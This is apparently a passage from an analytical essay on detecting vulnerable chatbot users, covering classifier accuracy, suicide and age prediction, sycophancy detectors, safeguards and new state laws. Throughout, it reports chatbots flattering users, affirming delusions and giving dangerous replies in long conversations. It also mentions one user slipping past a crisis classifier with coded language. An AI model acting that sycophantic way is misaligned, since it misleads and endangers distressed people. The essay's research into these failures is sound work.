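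False alarms also make the base rate uncertain. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy users, and the company did not correct for this, most of the 0.07% would be false alarms and the true rate would be nearer 0.02%.

The problem is worse for single messages, because OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.01% of them. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, only about 8% of the flagged messages would be true cases. A classifier that checks every message also has many chances to be wrong about the same person. If it flags 0.1% of harmless messages at random, then each week it will flag about one in ten of the healthy people who send 100 messages.

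However, the number of cases a company can prevent depends on a test's sensitivity, not its positive predictive value. False alarms determine how many people the company checks or protects needlessly. A second test can remove many false alarms, as further examinations do in lung cancer screening. Suppose a company uses the 95% test first, then applies a second test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity to everyone flagged. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, 53% of the people flagged by both will be true cases, although the overall sensitivity will fall to 81%. In practice, the tests would probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might well flag a novelist writing in the voice of a psychotic character.

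### Predicting suicide from medical records

Medical researchers have met the same problem in trying to predict suicide. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies, with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models scored well on overall accuracy, but in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

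More recent algorithms have much the same weakness. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. At the studies' average suicide rate of 0.7%, about 6% of the flagged patients died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were no better than traditional risk questionnaires.

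Researchers apply such results to another population using the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the share of non-cases that the test flags. Multiplying a person's odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. The algorithms had average ratios of about 6 to 10. The table shows Spittal and colleagues' calculations for a ratio of 10.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
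|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

At OpenAI's base rate of 0.07%, only 0.7% of the people flagged by a test with this ratio would be true positives. Prediction is also harder over a shorter period, because fewer people come to harm. About 6.5% of people discharged from a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. A test with a ratio of 20 would have a positive predictive value of 58% over the year and 30% over the four weeks.

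The way researchers test an algorithm can also exaggerate its accuracy. Algorithms had an average sensitivity of 82% for self-harm in studies that selected people who had harmed themselves and compared them with people who had not, but 46% in studies that followed whole groups. A company might similarly overestimate the accuracy of a chat classifier if it tests it on clear examples of distressed and contented users.

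Spittal and colleagues judge the algorithms too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who should get treatment. That is reasonable for expensive or intrusive treatments, but less clear for mild and cheap ones. In one study they cite, the 5% of mental health patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. If protection cut those patients' risk by 60%, as in the earlier examples, it would prevent about 29% of suicides among all the patients, almost as many as a population measure that cut everyone's risk by 30%. With a sensitivity of 45%, the same protection could prevent at most 27% of cases, even if every case arose in the high-risk group.

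Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) nevertheless tells clinicians not to use risk scores, or categories such as "low" and "high" risk, to predict suicide or to decide whom to treat or discharge. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* repeats this advice and supports it by noting that, of the people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide, 80% were rated "low" or "no" risk at their last assessment.

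Despite this figure, the ratings may have been informative. For example, if services rated 95% of their patients as low-risk, the other 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, and each would be nearly five times as likely to die as a patient rated low-risk. Most deaths would still occur in the low-risk group because it would contain most of the patients.

NHS England instead wants clinicians to talk with each patient about their needs and safety. Spittal and colleagues recommend a full assessment and effective aftercare for everyone treated in hospital for self-harm, which amounts to a population strategy within a high-risk group. A company with a billion users cannot offer each of them a clinician, so the nearest equivalent might be a model that responds well to distress in every conversation, whether or not a classifier has flagged it.

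### Detecting distress in chats

A chat classifier has an easier task than a suicide prediction algorithm in one respect, because it has to recognise what someone is expressing now rather than forecast what they will do over the next year.

The most complete accuracy figures come from a study of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the study's six authors. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each conversation four times, and flagged it if at least three judgements found possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the model's results, and found six true cases. The model had flagged all six and five other conversations, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%.

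With only six cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 100%. If it were 54%, and the other values were those in the earlier break-even example, the high-risk strategy would be better only if the high-risk group accounted for more than 92% of the harm. If it were 100%, the threshold would fall to 50%.

The base rate in this sample was 1%, which is high because people use Ash to talk about their mental health. OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users. At that base rate, roughly 15% of the people flagged by the same test would be flagged correctly, with a plausible range of 7 to 33%. The test might do better on a general assistant, since chats about recipes and homework should cause fewer false alarms than chats with a mental health app.

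The language model in this study checked conversations after they had ended. During conversations, Ash uses a separate classifier, which was less reliable. In an audit of 20,000 conversations, that classifier missed 80 that the language model flagged and clinicians confirmed as genuine. Both systems flagged another 456, which clinicians did not check. Even if all of those were genuine, the classifier caught only 85% of the genuine cases that the language model found. One user avoided detection by referring to self-harm with a private code of shapes and colours.

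Ash's ordinary model gave users details of crisis services in 77 of the 80 conversations the classifier missed. A model that responds well to everyone can therefore protect people a separate detection system misses. But Ash was built for this purpose, and a general assistant might do worse.

Delusions are harder to detect than suicidal thoughts, partly because people disagree about what counts as one. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each message in a chat endorsed a delusion, with the three previous messages as context. It compared the model's answers with the majority view of three human raters, who agreed with one another only moderately. The model had 67% precision and 80% recall on users' messages, and 75% precision and 82% recall on chatbots' messages.

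A model with 67% precision in a test would be far less precise in ordinary use, where delusional messages are much rarer. Suppose that a fifth of the test messages were delusional. The model would then have wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. At the same error rate on a service where only 0.01% of messages were delusional, about one flagged message in 1,200 would be a true case. The real precision would probably be higher than that, since most ordinary messages look nothing like a delusion.

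Moore and colleagues used a similar method on the logs of people who had suffered delusions. They say they built their tool to describe those logs rather than to detect delusional conversations in general. The tool scored each message from 0 to 10 for how well it matched a given behaviour, and a message usually had to score at least 7 to count. For most harm-related behaviours, they raised the cut-off to 9, which reduced the risk of false alarms but missed more true cases. A company that wanted to protect people might choose a lower cut-off.

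Emotional dependence is hard to detect because it is hard to decide which behaviour is a problem. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and the AI companion app Replika. Five people labelled 14 behaviours associated with unhealthy reliance, such as deferring to the AI on important decisions. Freely available language models detected 12 of the 14 satisfactorily in at least one of the configurations the researchers tried. That standard is generous, because a company would have to choose a configuration before seeing the results, and some of the behaviours occurred in only a few people.

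Even perfect detection of these behaviours would not reliably identify harm. At least one of them appeared in 63% of the conversations, but signs of harm appeared in 10.5%. If a company flagged every conversation with such a behaviour, at most one in six of those flagged would show signs of harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend acting on recurring combinations of behaviours rather than on single signs. They also had to remove 41 transcripts of fictional role-play by hand, more than a quarter of the original transcripts. A classifier in daily use would have to recognise such fiction by itself.

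Expert disagreement limits how well anyone can measure the accuracy of detection. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether a model's replies in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. The experts were judging replies rather than looking for vulnerable users, but their disagreement shows how uncertain expert labels can be. If two experts disagree about a quarter of the replies, no classifier can match both of them on those replies. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance, since two people who each called 80% of replies desirable at random would agree 68% of the time.

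### Predicting a user's age

Young age is the only kind of vulnerability that a large AI company openly tries to predict for each account. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, how long the account has existed, when they are active and how they use the service over time. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person discusses. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers. Adults wrongly classified as minors can remove those protections by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document.

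The system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. According to The Decoder and Sherwood News, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate would affect about 12 million of them. The 12% figure predates OpenAI's latest changes to its teen protections, so the current rate may be different.

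Age prediction has also put adults in the teenage version of ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from paying subscribers, some of whom said they would rather leave than send a selfie. Complaints cannot show how common the error is. OpenAI says that age prediction "is not perfect", but neither of its accounts of the system gives an error rate.

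Age is still much easier to predict usefully than psychosis, because so many users are young. If 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are under 18, the base rate is about 8%. Suppose the system catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would flag 88 million minors and 55 million adults, so 62% of the flagged users would be minors. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.07%, about 1% of the flagged users would be flagged correctly.

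A company can also check a user's age from a passport, but it can't check most other vulnerabilities this way, since no document proves that someone isn't suicidal or becoming delusional. Under-18s are therefore more like the Alaska Natives in the hepatitis B programme, because they are a large, clearly defined group that a company can protect as a whole. The benefit would depend on how much of the serious harm occurs among under-18s, which nobody has measured.

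An assistant that knows a user's age can still miss a crisis. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which can alert parents if a child seems to be in serious danger. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which adults posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Other conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder went on for up to an hour, also without triggering one.

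These tests show that serious failures can happen, but not how often. They also don't show whether the system failed to detect the danger or detected it and did not send an alert. A better classifier would help only in the first case.

### People, conversations and replies

A company could look for dangerous conversations or harmful replies instead of identifying vulnerable people. The table shows how a hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would perform on each target.

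| What the test looks for | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| A message with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| A ChatGPT user with such signs in a given week | 0.07% | 5.9% |
| A conversation on Ash involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 1% | 48% |
| A ChatGPT user under 18 | about 8% | 89% |
| A reply in which a closed commercial model switches sides to please the user | 5 to 17.5% | 83 to 95% |

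The last row uses results from Jiang and colleagues, who told models that the user preferred the opposite of the model's own opinion. The base rate of sycophantic replies would be lower in ordinary use, since people do not always state such a preference. But these replies are common enough that a fairly accurate test would produce relatively few false alarms.

No such test exists yet. Jiang and colleagues tested 14 sycophancy detectors, eight of which they had trained on labelled replies. Each detector received only the text of a reply. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen sycophantic reply higher than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The best detector averaged 70% across five families of models. It reached 88% on replies from the Mistral models, which were among the most sycophantic, but no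 detector exceeded 65% on replies from OpenAI's GPT models. On replies from the newest of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, the detectors did little better than guessing.

Jiang and colleagues found that asking a language model whether a reply was sycophantic worked worse on average than training a detector. However, they tried asking only two small models, and a leading model of late 2026 might do much better.

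Detectors also do worse on models they were not trained on, which is a problem for outside groups that want to monitor new products. In one experiment, detectors had an average AUROC of 67% on the model family they were trained on and 60% on other families. Training on several families at once helped considerably. A detector trained on nine open models reached 79% on the GPT models, meaning it ranked about four in five pairs of replies correctly.

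Part of the difficulty came from the study's design. Jiang and colleagues told the models not to mention the user's preference at the start of a reply, so that a detector couldn't rely on phrases such as "I like your choice". Real flattery is often more obvious. A single reply also doesn't show what the model would have said to someone with a different view.

A company could avoid that problem because it has both the user's message and the model. It could ask the model the question again without the user's opinion and check whether the answer changes. Jiang and colleagues labeled their data this way, with 30 answers to each version of a question. Using the method on live chats would extend their work, and it would suit a question with two clear answers better than a delusion that has developed over hundreds of messages.

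Other researchers have validated tools that grade replies for safety. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges between simulated users and chatbots, with similar numbers chosen from each of the ten levels of the researchers' automated safety score. This is a good test of whether the score matches doctors' judgements across its whole range, but it does not show how many false alarms would occur in real use, where most replies are harmless. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. The simulated users varied in how suicidal they were and how much they disclosed, so the tool's makers could include people who only hint at their distress.

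Most people who are told what they want to hear about a minor decision will be fine, so a sycophantic reply is not enough to identify a harmed user. A company could narrow its search by flagging conversations in which the user shows signs of a delusion and the assistant affirms it. This combination is a better indicator of harm than either sign alone. It would exclude distressed users who get careful replies and contented users who get flattery.

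### Who is missed?

Some vulnerable people say nothing that a classifier could detect. NHS England warns that people may deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear, and that fear of being admitted to hospital often stops them from speaking openly. Users might become similarly guarded if they learned that certain words would switch them to a different model or trigger a message to their parents. A classifier's sensitivity could therefore fall after a company began to act on its results, even if the classifier stayed the same.

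Some people become vulnerable only after they start using an assistant. NHS England notes that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and that many people who act on them had no plan to do so even minutes before. A label based on last month's chats would miss these people and those who first become delusional during a conversation.

Companies would have to follow changes over time to find vulnerable users, and there is little evidence on how well that works. Nguyen and colleagues argue that patterns across conversations matter more than single messages, and found signs of unhealthy reliance in only about 10% of users' messages. But half of the donated chat histories with usable dates covered no more than about two and a half hours, and most were too short to show someone becoming dependent over weeks or months.

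Accuracy figures from finished conversations, such as those for Ash, can also be too favourable. A system that has to flag people in time has less of the conversation to work from, so its sensitivity will usually be lower.

### Which companies publish accuracy figures?

No developer of a leading general-purpose assistant appears to have published both the sensitivity and specificity of a system it uses to protect vulnerable users. Slingshot AI has published both for the language model that audits Ash's conversations, and has also reported how many confirmed cases its live classifier missed.

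In its announcement about sensitive conversations, OpenAI explains the trade-off between precision and recall but gives no figure for either. It reports that GPT-5 gave desirable replies in 91 to 97% of difficult test conversations, depending on the topic. Those scores measure how the model responded, not whether OpenAI could identify the people who needed help. Anthropic has published some accuracy figures for the classifiers in its study of distorted conversations, but it used those classifiers to analyse past chats, not to protect people while they were chatting.

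A company could measure positive predictive value fairly easily by having clinicians review a few hundred of the conversations its system had flagged. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are among the users the system did not flag. At a base rate of 0.07%, clinicians would have to review the chats of about 143,000 randomly chosen users to find 100 true cases. They could review fewer chats by concentrating on users who fell just below the cut-off, but they would still need a random sample of the rest to find people whose distress the system had not recognised at all.

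## Does protecting flagged users work?

Finding a vulnerable user prevents harm only if the company then does something that lowers that user's risk. In the break-even formula, this reduction is *h*, which is 60% in the examples. OpenAI and Anthropic have added several safeguards for flagged users since 2025 and have tested how their models reply to people in crisis. But most of those tests measured the model that everyone gets, so they are weak evidence of what flagging adds.

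### What happens after a flag

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it changes | Does it reduce sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner (Claude) | Talk of suicide or self-harm, including in fiction | Adds links to human help | No |
| Routing (ChatGPT) | Signs of acute distress, or a sensitive topic | A different model writes the reply | Yes, if that model is less sycophantic |
| Safety summaries (ChatGPT) | Signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others in earlier chats | The model gets a note about those chats | Only in those cases |
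| Trusted contact (ChatGPT) | Serious talk of suicide by a user who has nominated someone | A friend or relative receives a message | No |
| ChatGPT for Teens | A stated or estimated age under 18 | Stricter rules for replies, and alerts to parents | Partly, through a rule about dependence |
| Break reminder (ChatGPT) | A very long session | Suggests a pause | No, but users who stop get less of it |

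On Claude.ai, a small classifier scans conversations as they happen. If it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner points the user to a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or other local services. Anthropic also has the classifier flag fictional scenarios about suicide, so it can catch people who present their own thoughts as a story, but it will flag novelists too. Those false alarms do little harm because the banner doesn't change the conversation, but this also means the banner can't stop the model from agreeing with a user's hopeless view of their life.

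When a prompt seems very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Google's Gemini shows crisis resources and does not continue the conversation, according to Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop of AI companies and clinicians. This rules out a sycophantic reply, but they warn that cutting someone off in a crisis may be harmful. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, cites a study in which safety measures hurt users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

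Routing most directly affects what a distressed adult reads. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a broader trigger, "sensitive and emotional topics", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The switch applies to single messages and is temporary.

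Routing has two weaknesses against sycophancy. A user who is elated about a supposed discovery may show no distress, so the system may never switch models. If it does switch late in a conversation, the new model has to continue from a history that includes everything the old one affirmed. Anthropic's tests with older conversations suggest that models recover much more easily when the subject is suicide than when the problem is flattery.

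Routing and banners respond to the current conversation, but a person may mention suicide on Monday and ask an apparently harmless question in a new chat on Tuesday. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced safety summaries for such cases. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

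The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusion or emotional dependence. Suppose a man spends a week convincing himself, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he has overturned physics, then opens a new chat and asks for help with a resignation letter. Unless he has mentioned hurting himself or someone else, the model will have no safety summary indicating that the letter may rest on a delusion. This gap matters because delusions can build up over many chats, and ordinary memory features may carry the false belief into new chats without a warning.

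### Bringing in other people

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a safeguard that relies on people outside the chat. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they also think the user may be in serious danger, the contact gets a brief message without any chat transcript. OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describes the trigger more narrowly, as talk of suicide.

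Human review can remove false alarms before anyone acts on them, and a worried friend can do more than a banner. The feature's main limit is that users have to sign up in advance, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how many have. If one user in ten signed up, and those users had average risk, the feature could reach at most a tenth of cases. Isolated people may have nobody to nominate, and someone in a delusional spiral may already have cut off the friends who would have checked on them.

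OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically gives the teen version to anyone who states an age of 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. This version has stricter rules on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. The rules also forbid ChatGPT from encouraging emotional dependence, using romantic language or implying that it has feelings. These last restrictions come closer to addressing sycophancy than most of the other safeguards do, and they apply whether or not the teenager seems distressed. However, OpenAI does not list dependence or flattery among the areas covered by its new under-18 safety tests.

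Break reminders appear when a session runs long. That is a sensible trigger, because very heavy use was the most visible trait in the chat logs of people who had suffered delusions. But a reminder is advice, like the counselling in Copenhagen, and the people most absorbed in a conversation may be the least likely to take it.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's largest reported improvement came from retraining ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, not from flagging users. The company reported three kinds of result for the new version of GPT-5, and the table shows how far undesired replies fell in each.

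| Topic | Estimated in real use | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The third column shows how psychiatrists and psychologists compared it with the older GPT-4o, using more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. The automated figures come from the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards, which rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and related problems.

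The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the other methods did, even though they compared the new model with the weaker GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had reported that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further cut of 65% would bring the total reduction to about 74%, nearly twice the 39% that the clinicians found. Both figures could be right, because the clinicians judged hard cases, where a model may improve less than in ordinary use.

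The automated test probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its tests around cases that existing models handled badly, so the old version was bound to score poorly. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to define a good reply. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, though some of the clinicians who advised OpenAI had also written ideal answers. Georgetown Law (2025) asked how independent they were, and criticised OpenAI for not explaining why it measured these problems and not others, such as substance abuse.

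For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credited the improvement in real use to the new model and additional safeguards together, so nobody can separate their effects. For delusions and dependence, it credited the model update. The October results therefore mainly show what a population measure can do for people at high risk. In the second invented population, changing the model for everyone was the better strategy if it cut the high-risk group's risk by at least 36%. The 39 to 52% reduction in bad replies that clinicians found would be enough if harm fell in proportion.

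### Long and repeated conversations

Retraining is less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but give a dangerous answer many messages later. In October, the company reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported further gains from safety summaries and related training. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests that spread the warning signs over several chats, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. These were artificial conversations that OpenAI had designed to be difficult.

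OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, but the 50% figure limits how high the rate of safe responses could have been. If it rose by half, it can't have started above 67%, or it would have ended above 100%. If it rose by 50 percentage points, it can't have started above 50%. Either way, the earlier model failed in at least a third of these test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a concern because an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later chats. In everyday conversations, people showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries rarely make ordinary replies worse, which is important because few users need the safeguard.

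Anthropic's models also did worse in its tests of longer conversations. When a single message showed clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1. In conversations of several turns, the figures were 86% and 56%. Opus 4.5 failed about ten times as often in the longer tests, but the two sets of tests covered different situations, and the longer tests had more demanding standards, such as offering help without being overbearing.

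Reporting only the single-message results would have hidden most of the difference between the models. Anthropic ran these tests without its usual system prompt and scored Claude's replies rather than the effect of the crisis banner. Like OpenAI's October results, these results measure the model that all users get.

### Outside tests and users' outcomes

Results from outside OpenAI are less encouraging. Stamatis and colleagues gave several models prompts about self-harm and suicide, and found that 12% of GPT-5's replies were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1, 29% for GPT-5.2 and 0.4% for the mental health chatbot Ash. The comparison with Ash should be treated with caution because the researchers have ties to its maker, but those ties don't explain why OpenAI's later models did worse than GPT-5. The later models' results suggest that an improvement in one version may not last into the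 next.

In the systematic review, 21 of 27 studies reported inadequate crisis detection. This counts the studies that raised the problem and is not a failure rate, and the studies varied greatly in size and design. In one of them, 88% of the chatbots tested shut down the conversation because of growing suicidal risk and then resumed it.

Outside researchers often can't test the safeguards that depend on flags. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, for example, tested nine models through a service for developers, which lacks the banners, routing and alerts of a consumer app. Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT's parental alerts was an exception because the testers used the app itself. In June 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* said the field still lacked a validated automated test of chatbot safety in mental health.

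These results all concern replies or alerts, not what happened to the users. A banner helps only if someone contacts a service and is safer as a result, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their safeguards measure neither. Research on ordinary care suggests that how people are put in touch with help matters. Saltz and Leibowicz cite evidence that teenagers with depression or anxiety do better when one provider introduces them directly to the next than when they get an electronic referral. They also point out that a hotline number is not a safety plan, which a patient and a clinician write together. Some people avoid hotlines because they fear staff will send the police or have them committed to hospital.

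A company could study outcomes without withholding help from anyone its classifier already flags. Users who score just below the cut-off for a banner are probably very similar to those just above it, but only those above it see the banner. If both groups consented to being followed, the company could estimate the banner's effect by comparing how many in each group sought help or harmed themselves. The estimate would apply only to people near the cut-off, not to those in the most obvious danger.

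### Laws for users in crisis and for minors

Most American chatbot laws require a high-risk strategy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for suicidal content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports company figures showing that the average teenager spends under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, so this rule is aimed at unusually heavy users. The law does not mention flattery or excessive agreement.

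From July 2027, companies must report to California each year how many crisis referrals they issued. These figures will be hard to interpret because a rise could come from better detection, more false alarms, more users or more distress. The law also doesn't require companies to report what happened after a referral.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the companion bot laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

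Whether these laws cover a general assistant depends on their wording. Most apply to chatbots that seem human and maintain a relationship with the user, but five states use broader definitions that cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Companies are contesting such definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that they are trying to get rules written that exempt some of their key products.

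New York has since passed a law that, from 1 January 2027, forbids companion chatbots to flatter users under 18, encourage them to keep secrets or claim to have emotions, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law is a high-risk strategy because it singles out minors, but it works like a population strategy within that group because it applies whether or not a child shows signs of distress. A company could comply by reducing flattery for everyone or by building a separate version for minors, which would not protect those the company mistook for adults.

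The law doesn't make clear how much agreement counts as flattery. Telling a 14-year-old that her essay is good may be flattery or an honest opinion, depending on how good the essay is. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which could make the law hard to enforce.

California took a different approach in September 2026. It will require chatbot developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The requirement targets one group of users, but it makes developers examine the model before a child comes to harm.

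### Demands to change the model for everyone

In a December 2025 letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 42 state attorneys general went beyond crisis protocols and demanded safety tests, recall procedures and clear warnings. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) gives 16 January 2026 as the deadline for commitments. The letter also asked companies to adopt policies on sycophantic outputs and to separate decisions about revenue from decisions about safety, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. These are mainly population measures, since a recall or a change in a company's incentives affects the model that all its customers use.

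The attorneys general can't compel a company to act by sending a letter, but they can warn it of lawsuits. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) reports their argument that sycophantic outputs are "dark patterns", or manipulative designs, and may already break state law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the eight states' claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then reinforced those users' delusions. OpenAI cited its protections for teenagers, parental controls and break reminders in reply. The states objected to a feature of the ordinary model, but most of OpenAI's reply concerned particular groups of users. The courts have not yet decided whether the claims are true.

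Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) is an early call for both strategies. It lists questions for regulators to ask AI companies. One is what a company does to identify high-risk users, such as those who disclose mental health problems, and to protect them from having harmful ideas reinforced. Another is how the company has assessed the effects of flattery on the general population's decisions and well-being.

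Its November 2025 proposals put more weight on population-wide measures. Companies would check whether their training data rewards agreement, stop paying executives for retaining customers through sycophantic designs, and withdraw a product if they could not control its dangerous sycophancy. They would also test whether longer memory makes sycophancy worse, which would help show whether the risk grows with exposure. They would regularly assess safety for children and share the assessments with auditors and government.

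Georgetown Law also wants companies to tell each user who has received harmful sycophantic replies, and to give specific examples. This would be a high-risk strategy that selects users by what the assistant did rather than by their health. It would reach people who showed no sign of distress, but companies would first have to find the replies, which is still hard to do from the text alone. Searching afterwards would, however, leave more time for checking than live detection does.

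## What does each strategy cost?

Making the model less sycophantic for everyone also makes it a little less warm, and the company may lose some customers. A high-risk strategy burdens the people a classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, but the company also has to monitor every other user to find them.

### Warmth and pushback

Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more than Opus 4.5. Haiku was better at correcting course in older conversations, but Anthropic found in testing that its pushback could feel excessive to users. Both models did well in the audit with simulated users, so the friendlier style was a disadvantage mainly when a model had to contradict its own earlier replies.

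Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied the trade-off in the opposite direction, by making models warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the results. They then asked the models factual questions on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

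| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |

The figures come from separate statistical analyses, so small differences between them mean little. But warmth did more damage when people were sad or mistaken, and a high-risk strategy is meant to protect people in distress. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. A company that ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

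Retraining alone did not cause the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.

The experiment shows that making a model warmer can make it more sycophantic, but not that a less sycophantic model has to be cold. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether a model can be both warm and accurate. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

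### Disputing what is true

A model that learns to resist false claims may also start resisting true ones, which researchers call overcorrection. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measured this in four small open models. The researchers trained each model to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason, then checked whether it would still change a wrong answer when given good evidence.

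In the worst case, a Llama model gave up correct answers 33 percentage points less often after the training, but accepted evidence against its wrong answers 49 to 54 points less often. If the two kinds of mistake matter equally, that is an improvement only if baseless objections make up at least 60% of these exchanges. Training for both goals at once helped, but the two abilities still did not improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

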